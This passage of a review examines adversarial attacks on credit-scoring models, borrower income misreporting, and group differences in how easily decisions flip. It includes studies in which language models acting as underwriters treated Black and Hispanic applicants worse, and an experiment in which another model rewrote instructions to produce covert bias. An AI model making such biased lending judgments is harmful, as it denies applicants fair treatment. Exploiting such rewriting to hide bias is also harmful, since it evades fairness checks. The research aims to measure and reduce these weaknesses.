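Niewzwaag and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer (a more elaborate neural network) on about 396,000 Lending Club loans to predict which borrowers would repay. FGSM, PGD and DeepFool could alter only the four features listed earlier, such as income and the balance on revolving credit. A fourth attack, salt-and-pepper noise, used no knowledge of the model. It set some of the same features to their minimum or maximum, and could also change the loan's purpose or the borrower's postcode.

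Everyone in the data had received a loan, so a refusal here means the model predicted a default. These results are for the logistic regression trained on unaltered files.

| Test files | Defaulters refused | Repayers approved | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.8% | 83.9% | 0.904 |
| FGSM or PGD | 65.0% | 83.9% | 0.862 |
| DeepFool | 56.2% | 83.9% | 0.870 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 73.7% | 80.6% | 0.861 |

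FGSM turned about one in seven of the refused defaulters into approvals, and DeepFool about one in four. DeepFool has no fixed limit on the size of its changes, so against a linear model it should be able to flip every refusal. The bounds on the rescaled features may have prevented this, and DeepFool's figure may understate how easily the model's decisions can be changed.

The approval rate for repayers stayed at exactly 83.9% under all three gradient attacks. Pushing their files toward approval would have raised it, so the attacks must not have changed those files. The method section supports this, because the researchers designed the attacks to push borrowers who had defaulted toward the "fully paid" outcome. The counts also support it. Each test set had about 12,300 defaulters, and the share of them predicted to default fell by 10.8 percentage points, or about 1,330 people, which matches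 the whole drop in predicted defaults.

The gradient attacks therefore measure changes from refusal to approval only among people who would default. They don't show how many good borrowers could lose an approval, or how many wrongly refused ones could gain one. Salt-and-pepper noise comes closer to measuring the first, because it also altered repayers' files. It raised the share of repayers refused from 16.1% to 19.4%, or roughly 1,650 more people per test set, while only about 260 more defaulters were approved. But the noise can set an income to the lowest or highest value in the data, which is a much larger error than a typical clerical one.

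### Why the defended model did better under attack

Niewzwaag and colleagues then trained the logistic regression on files of which a fifth had been altered by FGSM. Its AUC was 0.898 on unaltered files and 0.947 on attacked ones. It refused 71.0% of defaulters when their files were unaltered and 86.8% after the attack. A model that simply resisted the attack would have scored about the same on both.

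The researchers attribute the jump to FGSM's fixed-size shift in the four features, which the trained model learns to recognise as a sign of default because only defaulters' files were shifted. Suppose income is scaled from 0 to 1, and defaulters average 0.25 and repayers 0.30. A model trained on these files favours higher incomes, so the attack adds 0.1 to each defaulter's income, raising their average to 0.35. A model trained on the altered files can then learn to treat an income slightly above the repayers' average as a sign of default. DeepFool changes different files by different amounts, and training on it produced no such jump. The model refused 76.5% of defaulters before a DeepFool attack and 76.8% after.

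The 86.8% also suggests that nobody attacked the defended model directly. In a logistic regression, an attack aimed at approval moves each feature in whichever direction raises the score. If the attack uses the weights of the model under test, no defaulter's score can fall, so the model can't refuse more defaulters than before. The altered files were almost certainly computed from another model, probably the one trained on unaltered data. An attack using the defended model's own weights would leave its refusal rate for defaulters at 71.0% or lower.

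The good results for adversarial training thus show that a lender can learn to spot a known pattern of alteration when only borrowers who default produce it. A stricter test would also alter the files of borrowers who repay and recompute the attack after training.

### A second lender, and a doubt about the first

The same experiment on loans from Prosper, another US platform, suggests that models' predictions can be much easier to change. The neural network's AUC fell from 0.698 to 0.588 under FGSM and 0.545 under DeepFool, compared with a fall from 0.901 to 0.873 and 0.878 on Lending Club. On Prosper, the logistic regression's AUC fell less than the neural network's, from 0.702 to 0.666 under FGSM and 0.635 under DeepFool. The Prosper figures are less precise because each test set had only about 3,900 loans.

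The AUC of about 0.90 on unaltered Lending Club files is a reason for caution. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, warn that many prepared versions of the Lending Club data contain information that gives away the outcome. The gap between the two lenders doesn't prove that there was such a leak here. But if a model relies on a leaked field that the attack can't alter, its decisions will look steadier than those of a model a lender could use in practice.

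### Files that have to add up

An attack that changes one number in a loan file can make it inconsistent with another number in the file. A three-year loan of $10,000 at 12% a year has a monthly instalment of $332. If an attack raises the loan to $10,500 but leaves the instalment unchanged, a simple check will reject the file, because the instalment should be $349.

Simonetto and colleagues used an attack that respects such relationships. It combines a gradient search with an evolutionary one, which keeps the most promising altered files and varies them further. They held fixed the features that Lending Club controls and attacked only bad loans that a model had caught. Before the attack, five types of neural network each caught between 66% and 70% of the bad loans. Afterwards, four caught 8% or less, and one of those caught none. The fifth, which is designed to select a limited set of features,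 still caught 54%. A lender that compared the five on ordinary accuracy would not have seen this difference.

Adversarial training raised one network's performance under attack from 8% to 70%, but another's only from 2% to 10%. After the same training, two other networks no longer detected most bad loans, even in unaltered files.

These falls are far steeper than those on Niewzwaag and colleagues' Lending Club models, probably in part because this attack could change more than four features. With each extra feature, an attack can move the score further.

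The way a tester enforces the rules matters as much as the rules themselves. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked the same neural network in several ways with the same budget, using Lending Club loans and three sets of payment fraud data. One method ignores the rules until the end, then discards invalid files. Another repairs the file after every step, for example by recalculating the instalment. A stricter version of the second method also freezes fields that a borrower can't change, such as credit bureau records. The Lending Club results are averages over three runs.

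| How the attack treats the rules | Flips in valid files | Share of all flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them; tester discards invalid files | 3.7 | 0.1% |
| Repairs the file after every step | 2,071.0 | 73% |
| Repairs the file and freezes bureau fields | 2,832.3 | 100% |

The figure in the first row is low because the attack seldom produced a valid file. On its own, it would make the model's output seem almost impossible to change. The last row, for the same model, amounts to about one in ten of the roughly 26,800 loans in the test set.

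Freezing the bureau fields didn't reduce the number of flips. The attack that only repaired files flipped about 2,830 predictions in total, almost as many as the one that could no longer change bureau records. The model evidently relied enough on fields the borrower supplies for the attack to work without the bureau fields. In one online payment dataset, however, freezing the fields outside the attacker's control cut valid flips from 93.7 to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the danger depends on how much a model relies on features an attacker can change.

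Not every flip in the last row involves deceit. The borrower's fields include the loan amount and term, and someone who asks for and gets a smaller loan hasn't lied. The count also combines flips toward approval with flips toward refusal, so it doesn't show who would benefit.

A budget of 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation in Zeng and colleagues' study, but a tenth of a feature's range in Niewzwaag and colleagues' study. For income, a tenth of a standard deviation is about $6,200 in Niewzwaag and colleagues' data. Neither budget reflects what a change would cost the borrower. Zeng and colleagues call theirs a first stress test and recommend budgets based on money, profit and the attacker's costs. When they tested XGBoost on its own, they ignored the rules during the attack and discarded invalid files at the end, so they may have understated its vulnerability for the reason shown in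 the first row.

### The wording of a loan request

Borrowers control all of the free text in an application, and it doesn't have to satisfy an instalment formula. Schwab and Kriebel (2026), in *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring*, studied models that read the descriptions borrowers write on peer-to-peer platforms. Small changes in wording that kept the meaning could substantially alter a model's output. Such changes carry no information about repayment, so a borrower may pay a higher rate because of how she phrased an honest request.

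Schwab and Kriebel tried two remedies. Adversarial training made the models more robust without making their predictions worse. Replacing the exact wording of a borrower's description with a summary of its topics gave a more stable picture of what the borrower had written. In their economic analysis, the more robust models mispriced fewer loans, which benefited both borrowers and lenders.

*Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* finds that language models such as ChatGPT make loan applications better written and more impressive to readers, but also more alike, so lenders learn less from them and allocate credit less well. Lenders undo some of this damage when they respond by relying more on hard figures. The accuracy of those figures, including stated income, then matters more.

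### What people misstate

Field evidence shows that some borrowers misstate much more than these tests assume. According to National Mortgage News' *Stated-Income Loans Invite Fraud*, one mortgage lender took 100 loans for which it had accepted the borrower's stated income and checked those incomes against tax records. Ninety percent were overstated by at least 5%, and almost 60% by more than 50%. For someone with Lending Club's median income of $64,000, a 50% overstatement is $32,000, about five times the income budget in Zeng and colleagues' test. One unnamed lender's 100 loans can't show how common such overstatements are across the market, but they show that a test with a small budget may miss the misstatements that matter most.

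Garmaise (2015), in *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance*, found a subtler sign of misreporting: significantly more mortgage borrowers reported assets just above a round number than just below it. Those just above were almost 25 percentage points more likely to fall behind on payments, and over 40 points more likely if nobody had verified the assets. Real misreporting can therefore indicate a bad risk, as the altered files did for the defended model. But the average delinquency rate was 20%, so even with the extra 25 points, more than half of the borrowers just above a round number probably kept up their payments. A model that treated every such figure as a sign of default would refuse many borrowers who would have kept up their payments.

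Someone other than the borrower sometimes changes the file. PointPredictive, which sells fraud detection software, estimates that more than a fifth of car loans have inflated incomes, according to the Wall Street Journal's *An $809 Car Payment, a $660 Income*, but the company's data can't show whether the dealer or the buyer was responsible. *Liar's Loan* notes that mortgage brokers were paid mainly for the volume of loans they arranged, not for how those loans performed. Blackburn and Vermilyea cite a memo about loan officers' attempts to get Chase's automated underwriting software to approve mortgages with unverified incomes and assets. Because dealers, brokers and loan officers handle many applications, they can learn things about a model's behavior that a single applicant can't.

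### What lenders check

Lenders verify only some of the fields on an application. Lending Club's *When and Why We Verify Income and Income Source* reports that the company verified income or its source on 69.6% of its loans since 2008. The two checks differ, since confirming that someone has an employer doesn't confirm what the employer pays. Bank Innovation's *Nearly a Third of Lending Club Borrowers' Income Is Not Verified* reports that, for the first nine months of 2015, Lending Club verified income on 28% of loans, only its source on 43%, and neither on 29%.

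Lending Club's securities filings mark verified fields with a star. One borrower in July 2020 has a star beside her income but not her job title, length of employment or home ownership. The filings list credit bureau information separately. Prosper checks income and employment on more than 70% of its loans, according to American Banker's *Biggest online lenders don't always check key borrower details*, but tells investors to assume that this information is unverified.

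Car lenders have sometimes checked far less. CBT News' *Subprime Blind! Make Your Dealer Accountable* reports that Santander Consumer, a large lender to people with poor credit, verified income for only 8% of the borrowers in one group of loans. But newer rules have nearly eliminated US mortgages without full documentation, so the evidence of large overstatements in mortgages comes from a market that has mostly disappeared.

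These practices suggest a better attack than the ones above. Niewzwaag and colleagues' models use Lending Club's verification status as an input, yet the attacks could change a verified income as freely as an unverified one. A tester could allow almost no change to income where the lender has verified it, and a larger change where it hasn't. The balance on revolving credit and the share in use need different treatment because both normally come from a credit bureau. A borrower can change them by paying down a card but not by typing a different number.

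### Who can misstate, and who can't prove the truth

Income verification affects people differently depending on how they earn. Suppose a lender requires an income of at least $48,000, and two applicants each earn $50,000. One is salaried, and her payslips confirm the figure. The other runs a market stall, and her latest tax return covers a bad year in which she made $44,000. If the lender relies on documents, it refuses the stallholder. If it accepts stated incomes, it approves both, along with a third applicant who earns $40,000 and claims $50,000.

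Mortgages with little documentation attracted both honest and dishonest borrowers. Ambrose, Conklin and Yoshida (2015) attribute most of the extra risk in these loans to borrowers who could have verified their income but chose not to, and who were more likely to exaggerate it. They warn that ending such loans would make it harder for the self-employed to get credit. Informal income is not necessarily inflated, so a lender that treats a missing payslip as a sign of dishonesty will penalise people for the kind of work they do.

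Misreporting also varies by place. Mian and Sufi's *Fraudulent Income Overstatement on Mortgage Applications during the Credit Expansion* compares the growth of incomes on mortgage applications from 2002 to 2005 with the growth of incomes reported to the tax authorities in the same zip codes. If application incomes grew by 30% and tax-reported incomes by 10%, the overstatement would be 20 percentage points. Overstatement was highest where incomes and credit scores were low. Part of the gap could reflect real differences between home buyers and their neighbours, although independent measures also found more mortgage fraud in these places. Garmaise found misreporting most frequent in areas with low financial literacy or low social capital. Neither result shows whether borrowers in these areas were more willing to misstate their finances or whether brokers did it for them.

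Equifax, which sells income verification, states in a sponsored article in Auto Finance News that about 80% of lower-income car loan applicants overstate their income, while roughly 75% of those earning $50,000 or more understate it. But if Equifax's records miss cash earnings or a second job, an honest applicant will look poorer than she is and appear to have overstated her income.

Mistakes about income may also harm poorer borrowers more. In *Collateral Damage*, Garmaise, Jansen and Winegar (2025) studied car loans after manufacturers discontinued a model, which made the car less valuable as security. They conclude that economically disadvantaged borrowers depend more than others on lending against income. If so, an error in recorded income is more likely to change the decision for them than for someone whose loan depends mainly on the car's value.

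All these differences follow income, occupation or place. They become differences between demographic groups to the extent that the groups earn their living in different ways or live in different areas, so even two groups with identical scores can have different flip rates. In the earlier example of two groups with bell-shaped scores, a third of group A's refused applicants were close enough to the cut-off to flip. Suppose two groups both have group A's scores, but the lender has verified the income of 70% of refused applicants in one and 40% in the other. If only unverified incomes can be wrong, the upward flip rates are 10% and 20%. A test that gives everyone the same budget would show 33% for both groups and miss this gap.

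The example assumes that verification is unrelated to the score, but Lending Club uses its models to select some of the applications it checks. An auditor who sets budgets by verification status should therefore compare applicants within the same score band and ask how the lender decided whose income to verify.

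## What experiments show about groups in credit data

Testing whether real groups of borrowers differ in flip rates requires loan files that record each person's group, a model to attack, and enough approvals and refusals in every group. Hardly any public data meet all three conditions. Lenders are typically unwilling to share their records, as *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* notes, so most researchers use the same few datasets.

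### What public credit data contain

In *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems*, Giang Thi Thu, Doan and colleagues (2024) looked for credit datasets with more than 500 records and at least one protected attribute, and chose five. All five include sex and most include age, but the researchers list race for none of them.

Of the five datasets, only the smallest, with 690 credit card applications, records whether the applicant got the card. The other four record whether a customer was a good or bad risk, so a "refusal" in an experiment on these data usually means that the researcher's own model predicted a default. Bad risks can also be scarce. One dataset covers 8,755 customers of a Central Asian fintech company, only about 700 of them bad risks. If a researcher holds back a quarter of the records for testing, the test set will contain about 175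 bad risks, men and women combined, but a reliable comparison of flip rates can require several hundred people in each group.

Many researchers test their methods on the Adult census records. Rivas and Frank used them to show that an attack widened the gap between men and women by about five points, but their result concerns predicted incomes, not loans. *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy* warns that a seemingly fair model can show large gaps between groups under perturbation, which is a reason to run such tests on lending data too.

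### Distance to approval in five datasets

Cavus and Yardimci made the broadest comparison of groups in credit data. They trained logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting on three-quarters of each of five datasets, then took up to 50 refused people per group from the remaining quarter. For each person, they looked for the nearest approved profile with the What-If method and the evolutionary search described earlier, and with NICE, which starts from a similar approved person and swaps in one feature at a time to keep the number of changes small. They ran these three searches on 1,119 refusals, for 3,357 evaluations in total, but this averages only about 75 refusals for each model and dataset.

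The last column below shows the disadvantaged group's approval rate under logistic regression, divided by the other group's. For the Adult data, "approval" means a prediction of high income.

| Dataset | People | Group classed as disadvantaged | Comparison group | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 800 | Women, and men who are not single | Single men | 0.97 |
| Taiwan Credit | 7,000 | Women | Men | 0.57 |
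| HELOC (home equity credit) | 7,000 | Oldest account under 15 years | Oldest account 15 years or more | 1.78 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 25,000 | Under 35 | 35 and over | 1.00 |
| Adult | 32,561 | Women | Men | 0.32 |

The gap between groups depended more on the search method than on the model. It was largest under What-If and almost absent under the evolutionary search. Differences between the search methods were statistically significant for distance (p = 0.014), while differences between the three kinds of model were not (p = 0.058). Some individual datasets were exceptions, such as the Taiwan data, where women had to change 0.78 more features than men under logistic regression but only 0.15 more under gradient boosting.

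The statistical evidence is weaker than these p-values suggest. Cavus and Yardimci used the Friedman test, which ranks the alternatives within each dataset. With three alternatives and five datasets, its statistic can't exceed 10, yet they report 11.09 for one comparison of search methods. They must have counted several results from the same dataset separately. Such results aren't independent, so the p-value is probably too small. The result for the three kinds of model narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold, so it doesn't show that the choice of model is unimportant.

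Counting every gap that favours the disadvantaged group as zero can also create a false gap. If two groups are equal and chance produces measured gaps of +0.01 and −0.01, the recorded gaps are 0.01 and 0, which average 0.005 instead of 0. The noisier the search method, the larger this false gap. Some of the difference between What-If and the evolutionary search could therefore come from noise rather than a greater burden on one group.

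The gaps were also small. Before any attempt to correct the models, the average gap in distance was 0.0076, where distance is the average change across all features on a scale from 0 to 1. In a dataset with 23 features, that gap is equivalent to changing one feature by an extra 17% or so of its range.

Two of the five comparisons provide little evidence about protected groups. The HELOC comparison divides people by the age of their oldest account, which is not a protected attribute and is a normal input to a credit score. People can also leave the disadvantaged group as their accounts age. The German Credit comparison uses a more suitable attribute, but it combines sex with marital status, and the test set contained only 14 refused people from the disadvantaged group.

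The approval ratios also suggest that the researchers may have accidentally coded default as the favourable outcome in the Taiwan and HELOC datasets. In the Taiwan data, a ratio of 0.57 means that the model approved at most 57% of women, although about 78% of cardholders did not default. A logistic regression that refuses only people with less than a 50% chance of repaying would normally approve far more. In HELOC, people with shorter credit histories were apparently approved 1.78 times as often as people with longer ones, the opposite of what a lender would expect. Reversed coding would explain both figures. It would also mean that the "refused" people were those the model expected to repay, and that the study measured how far they were from losing an approval.

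Cavus and Yardimci also tried to make the models fairer by giving more weight to rare combinations of group and outcome in the training data. This often brought the groups' approval rates closer together. In HELOC, it equalised approval rates among people with the favourable outcome under logistic regression. But across all the datasets, the average gap in distance rose from 0.0076 to 0.0121. These averages treat gaps in one direction as zero, so the increase may be partly noise. Still, the result gives lenders no reason to assume that equal approval rates bring equal distances.

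### The same change applied to two versions of a person

Two groups can differ in flip rates because their members have different incomes and debts. Li, Ma and colleagues (2024) removed that difference in *Perturbation Effects on Accuracy and Fairness among Similar Individuals*. Their attack, RIFair, copies a person's record, changing only protected traits such as sex, race or age. It then finds the feature with the most influence on the two predictions, gives it the same new value in both records, and repeats. The attack succeeds if either prediction becomes wrong or the two predictions differ.

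The experiments tested seven neural networks on four datasets. On average, the attack could make a network treat the two versions differently for 73% of people. The figure ranged from 23% for BERT, a language model, to 99% for the Wide & Deep network. About 27% of people kept predictions that were both correct and the same for both versions.

Li and colleagues explain the split by measuring sensitivity, the change in the score divided by the size of the perturbation. Two versions with the same score can differ in sensitivity and so need changes of different sizes before the decision flips, as with the low earner and the high earner in the earlier example. In the experiments, the two versions' scores usually moved in the same direction but often by different amounts.

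In one example from employment records, a model gave a 16-year-old Black girl a 12% chance of having a job, and an 11% chance when the record listed her as two or more races. RIFair changed "Grade 10" to "Grade degree" and replaced her age with a marker for an unknown word. The chances rose to 42% and 52%, so only the second crossed the 50% threshold. A clerk or applicant would be unlikely to make these changes.

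The study doesn't show that this happens in lending. Three of its datasets concern income, reoffending and employment. The fourth, which Li and colleagues describe as loan approval, records clients' responses to a bank's marketing campaign. The rates also combine all groups, so they don't show whether women or Black people lost favourable predictions more often than others.

More importantly, the networks took the protected traits as inputs. If a lender leaves race out of its model, two applicants who differ only in race have identical inputs, and any perturbation affects them equally. RIFair would find no difference between them, even if Black applicants as a group had much smaller margins. The method is more relevant to models that use names, addresses or free text, because these can reveal a person's group without stating it.

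### Language models as underwriters

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT can read a loan application as text and recommend a decision. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) gave such models real mortgage applications from the HMDA records, assigning each a race and a credit score. The models recommended denying Black applicants more often, and charging them higher interest rates, than white applicants with otherwise identical applications. Black applicants needed credit scores about 52 points higher to get the same approval rate as white applicants.

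The 52 points can be read roughly as a difference in margin. If a white applicant scores 30 points above the model's cutoff for him, a Black applicant with the same file would, on average, score about 22 points below the cutoff for her. An error that lowered both scores by 10 points would not change either decision, but a 40-point error would lead the model to refuse the white applicant. A Black applicant would need a score 52 points higher than his to have the same 30-point margin.

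With the main model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, the gap in approval rates was 8.5 percentage points at average credit scores and 13.3 at low ones. The gap would be wider at low scores if stating an applicant's race always shifted the model's assessment by the same amount and more low-scoring applicants were close to the cut-off. It would also be wider if the model gave race more weight when an application looked risky. Approval rates alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

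Bowen and colleagues also found gaps when they signalled race only through names or cities. The models they tested gave worse recommendations to older applicants, whereas *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) reports that some models consistently favoured older and male loan applicants.

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 mortgage applications that lenders had refused in 2023, all from areas where many residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian. They copied each application and changed only the neighbourhood, keeping the applicant's income, debts and loan the same. The new neighbourhood was a mostly white area in the same metropolitan region with a similar average income. They then ran both versions through four small open models.

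Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications from Hispanic areas of New York and 34.0% of copies with two facts about the neighbourhood changed. Those changes therefore reversed at least a fifth of the decisions. The true share could be higher, because any approvals that became refusals would partly offset the refusals that became approvals.

Agarwal and colleagues also varied the models' instructions. The figures below are average gaps in refusal rates between the two versions, in percentage points.

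| Model | No extra instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | Near zero | 1.8 |

An added instruction halved the gap in one model and slightly widened it in another. A fourth version, which told the models to be fair and obey anti-discrimination law, raised Qwen's gap to 6.8 points. But in Bowen and colleagues' experiment, telling the model to "use no bias" eliminated the gap in approvals and cut the gap in interest rates by about 60%. Bowen and colleagues stated each applicant's race openly, which may be easier for a model to disregard than a neighbourhood. The two experiments also used different models, and Agarwal and colleagues wrapped their instructions in a format that most of their models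 had not been trained on. Neither experiment shows that an instruction that works in one lender's system will work in another's.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared the reasons given for refusal when a model had refused both versions. Llama-3.1-8B cited insufficient collateral for 39.7% of applications from Hispanic areas of New York and for 25.4% of their copies, although the loan-to-value ratio was the same in both versions. Mistral refused the two versions at almost the same rate, but in New York it gave the reason "Other" for 51.3% of refused applications from Hispanic areas and 7.7% of their copies. An applicant who learns that her debts are too high can try to reduce them, but one who is told only "Other" doesn't know what to change. Two groups can therefore have equal refusal rates, and perhaps equal margins, while one has less practical chance of recourse.

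These results probably overstate what would happen at a lender. The HMDA files contain no credit scores or savings, so the models had less financial information to weigh against the neighbourhood. Real lenders had already refused all the applicants, and the sample may contain more borderline cases than a lender normally sees. The models were also far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and no human reviewed their decisions.

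### Equal approvals, unequal flips

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) comes closest to showing that two groups can have the same approval rate but different flip rates. Tripathy and Buckmann wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or typically white name. The models they tested approved both groups at the same rate and with the same confidence.

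The researchers then looked at the activations, the numbers that a model computes between reading an application and giving a decision. They calculated the average difference in activations between the two sets of names and added multiples of it to the activations for individual applications. This could reverse nearly all the decisions, but mainly in one direction. For instance, pushing white-named applications toward the pattern for Black names changed many decisions, far more than the opposite push did. Which direction had more effect depended on the model, and it was opposite for Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

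An applicant can't alter a model's activations, and the pushes were large, from 5 to 40 times the average difference between the names. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often realistic errors would flip a decision, but it does show that a test of approval rates can miss an asymmetry inside the model. Tripathy and Buckmann also exploited the weakness in a more practical way, by having another language model repeatedly rewrite the instructions. The rewritten instructions produced significant bias against applicants with Black-sounding names without explicitly requiring it.

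### When only the writing changes

People with different backgrounds tend to write differently, so a model that reacts to style may treat groups differently even without data on group membership. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives a single example. A model refused a loan when the application contained frequent grammatical errors, and approved it when the same financial details appeared in flawless English. The applicant wanted $3,064, earned $55,816 and had a credit score of 584. Schwab and Kriebel's tests on loan descriptions confirm that neutral changes in wording can alter a credit model's output, but one would also need to know whether those changes affect one group more often.

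The most careful test of this uses complaints about financial companies instead of loan applications. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), language models instructed to keep every fact rewrote 1,000 complaints in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social classes. Three AI systems then decided whether each complainant should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

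Complaints written in the style of an older, college-educated or higher-class person got slightly better results. The rates of monetary awards differed between groups by at most half a percentage point. But two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system.

The gap between groups can be small even when decisions flip often, because flips in opposite directions cancel. For example, if 3 in 100 complaints win money only when written in the college-educated style, and 2.5 in 100 only when written in the other style, the gap is 0.5 percentage points. Yet the decision depends on the style in 5.5% of complaints.

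Two independent language models flagged important factual changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of the rewrites. When Priest removed the flagged rewrites, decisions by GPT-4o-mini, one of the systems tested, still differed 94% as often as before, so altered facts explain little of its instability.

Rewriting every complaint into one plain style before the decision cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its class gap by 87%. It also reversed two of another system's gaps, and it didn't make individual decisions measurably more stable. A lender that standardises loan descriptions should therefore check both the average gap and how often individual decisions flip. It is unknown whether loan decisions would show similar numbers, because Priest's systems awarded money in only about a tenth of cases and their instructions described such awards as rare. Every complaint appeared in every style, so the experiment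 measures the effect of style. It doesn't test whether decisions are easier to flip for the complaints that poorer or less educated people actually write.

### What no experiment has measured

No published study appears to have measured flip rates by race using a real lender's model and that lender's applications. Many of the attacks on credit models use Lending Club data, which does not record race or sex. Meyer et al. and Cooper et al. compared groups in mortgage records, but they varied the model's training data rather than applicants' details. The language model experiments vary applicants' details and compare groups, but they use general-purpose models that no lender is known to rely on for credit decisions.

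No one has separately reported upward flips, from refusal to approval, and downward flips, from approval to refusal. Cavus and Yardimci studied only refused applicants, so apart from the possible coding error in two datasets, their work doesn't show how easily approved borrowers in each group could lose a loan. It is also unreported whether a robustness gap in lending persists when the perturbation budget reflects which incomes the lender verified.

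Suitable records exist. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, combines applicants' race and financial details with the recommendations of race-blind automated underwriting systems. It found that observable risk factors explain most of the racial gap in refusals, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points, and that risk factors missing from the data explain at least some of the rest. But a single recommendation does not show what the system would have recommended if the applicant's income had been 5% lower. To find out, researchers would have to run altered applications through the system or train a substitute model on its recommendations, though the substitute's decision boundary may differ from the system's.

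## Whether fairness constraints make a model easier to move

A lender can reduce a gap in approvals or errors between groups by adding a fairness constraint when it trains its model. This moves the decision boundary, so it can also change how many applicants fall close to the boundary. *On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that such constraints make models easier to attack. *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy* (Chai, Jang and colleagues) argues that defending a model's accuracy against attack also defends its fairness, and vice versa. These claims do not necessarily conflict, because the first concerns how fairness constraints affect vulnerability and the second concerns whether protecting accuracy also protects fairness. Most of the evidence comes from images and income records.

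### Moving the boundary into a crowd

For Tran and colleagues, a model is fair if it has the same error rate in every group. To get closer to that, they add a penalty during training:

total loss = average loss + λ × Σ |loss in group g − average loss|,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and λ = 0 is ordinary training.

Their theorem covers a model with one feature, one cut-off and two equally large groups whose values on that feature follow bell curves of different widths. The groups are the two outcomes the model predicts, which in lending are default and repayment. Suppose defaulters' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, repayers' scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, and the lender approves everyone above the cut-off.

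| Aim of the cut-off | Equal error rates | Fewest errors | Fewest errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 1.00 | 1.42 | 1.57 |
| Defaulters approved | 15.9% | 7.8% | 5.9% |
| Repayers refused | 15.9% | 21.5% | 23.7% |
| Average error rate | 15.9% | 14.6% | 14.8% |
| Borrowers with a correct decision that a change of 0.25 could reverse | 5.0% | 4.1% | 3.8% |

The error rates are equal when the cut-off is the same number of standard deviations from both averages. That gives c = (3 − c)/2, so c = 1. A lender that only wants to minimise total errors chooses 1.42 and refuses more than a fifth of the repayers, because their scores are widely spread. To equalise the error rates, it has to lower the cut-off toward the defaulters, whose scores lie close together. More people then have scores near the cut-off, and so have small margins. A lender that expects an attack instead raises the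 cut-off, to where fewer scores lie near it.

Tran and colleagues prove that the three cut-offs come in this order if one group's spread isn't too much larger than the other's and the perturbation budget is at most half the distance between the averages. They also prove that, of all cut-offs between the two averages, the fair one gives the smallest average distance to the boundary. A stronger penalty moves the cut-off further until the error rates are equal, which happens here at λ = 1/3.

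Their experiments use neural networks and three image datasets: faces (UTKFace), clothing and CIFAR-10. Raising λ made error rates more equal but higher, and sharply reduced the average distance to the boundary. In the UTKFace ethnicity task, an attack reversed up to 9% more correct predictions in the fair models than in the ordinary ones.

The distance measurements are less convincing than the attack results. The researchers used the difference between the model's two highest class probabilities as a proxy for each image's distance from the decision boundary. That difference shrinks whenever a model becomes less confident, even if the boundary doesn't move. The attack results don't have this problem. They count only predictions that were correct before the attack, and the fair models had fewer correct predictions that an attack could change.

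Tran and colleagues also propose a remedy, a ramp loss that is capped at 1. The usual loss functions keep growing as a misclassified case gets farther from the boundary, so a few badly misclassified cases can move the boundary a long way. Without the cap, a repayer with a score of −5 would add 6 to the loss instead of 1. In the image tests, fair models trained with the ramp loss made fewer ordinary errors and were harder to attack.

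### Output classes are not demographic groups

The theorem builds on work by Xu and colleagues (2021), who found that adversarial training makes accuracy more unequal between image classes. In the table, moving the cut-off from 1.42 to 1.57 likewise widens the difference in error rates between repayers and defaulters from 13.7 to 17.8 percentage points. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* reports gaps between image classes even when every class has the same number of training images. Ordinary models have these gaps too, and adversarial training tends to widen them. Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, found that the gap in accuracy under attack grows with the perturbation budget used in training.

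The gaps these papers call unfair are between classes, which are the outcomes the model predicts, and each demographic group contains members of every class. A lender is supposed to treat people who will default differently from people who will repay. A large gap between classes can also produce only a small gap between groups. Suppose a model makes errors on 10% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in each group. If 80% of group A and 60% of group B would repay, the error rates are 14% in A and 18% in B. The gap is 20 percentage points between the classes and 4 between the groups, and the group gap would be zero if both groups repaid at the same rate.

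With demographic groups, a fairness constraint can move the decision boundary away from where applicants are concentrated rather than toward it. In the earlier example of two groups with bell-shaped scores, averaging 1.0 and 0.3, a cut-off of 0 gave approval rates 22 points apart. Lowering the cut-off to −1 reduces that difference to 7 points, though the lender makes riskier loans. It also reduces the share of applicants within 0.25 of the cut-off, from 12% to 3% in group A and from 19% to 9% in group B. Group B still has the larger share near the cut-off, and the ratio between the two groups' shares has grown. But far fewer decisions are easy to move, which is the opposite of what the theorem would suggest.

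The theorem is therefore sound, but it doesn't show that equalising approvals between women and men would weaken a credit model. That depends on which rate the lender equalises and how many applicants are near the resulting decision boundary.

### When resisting one attack helps against another

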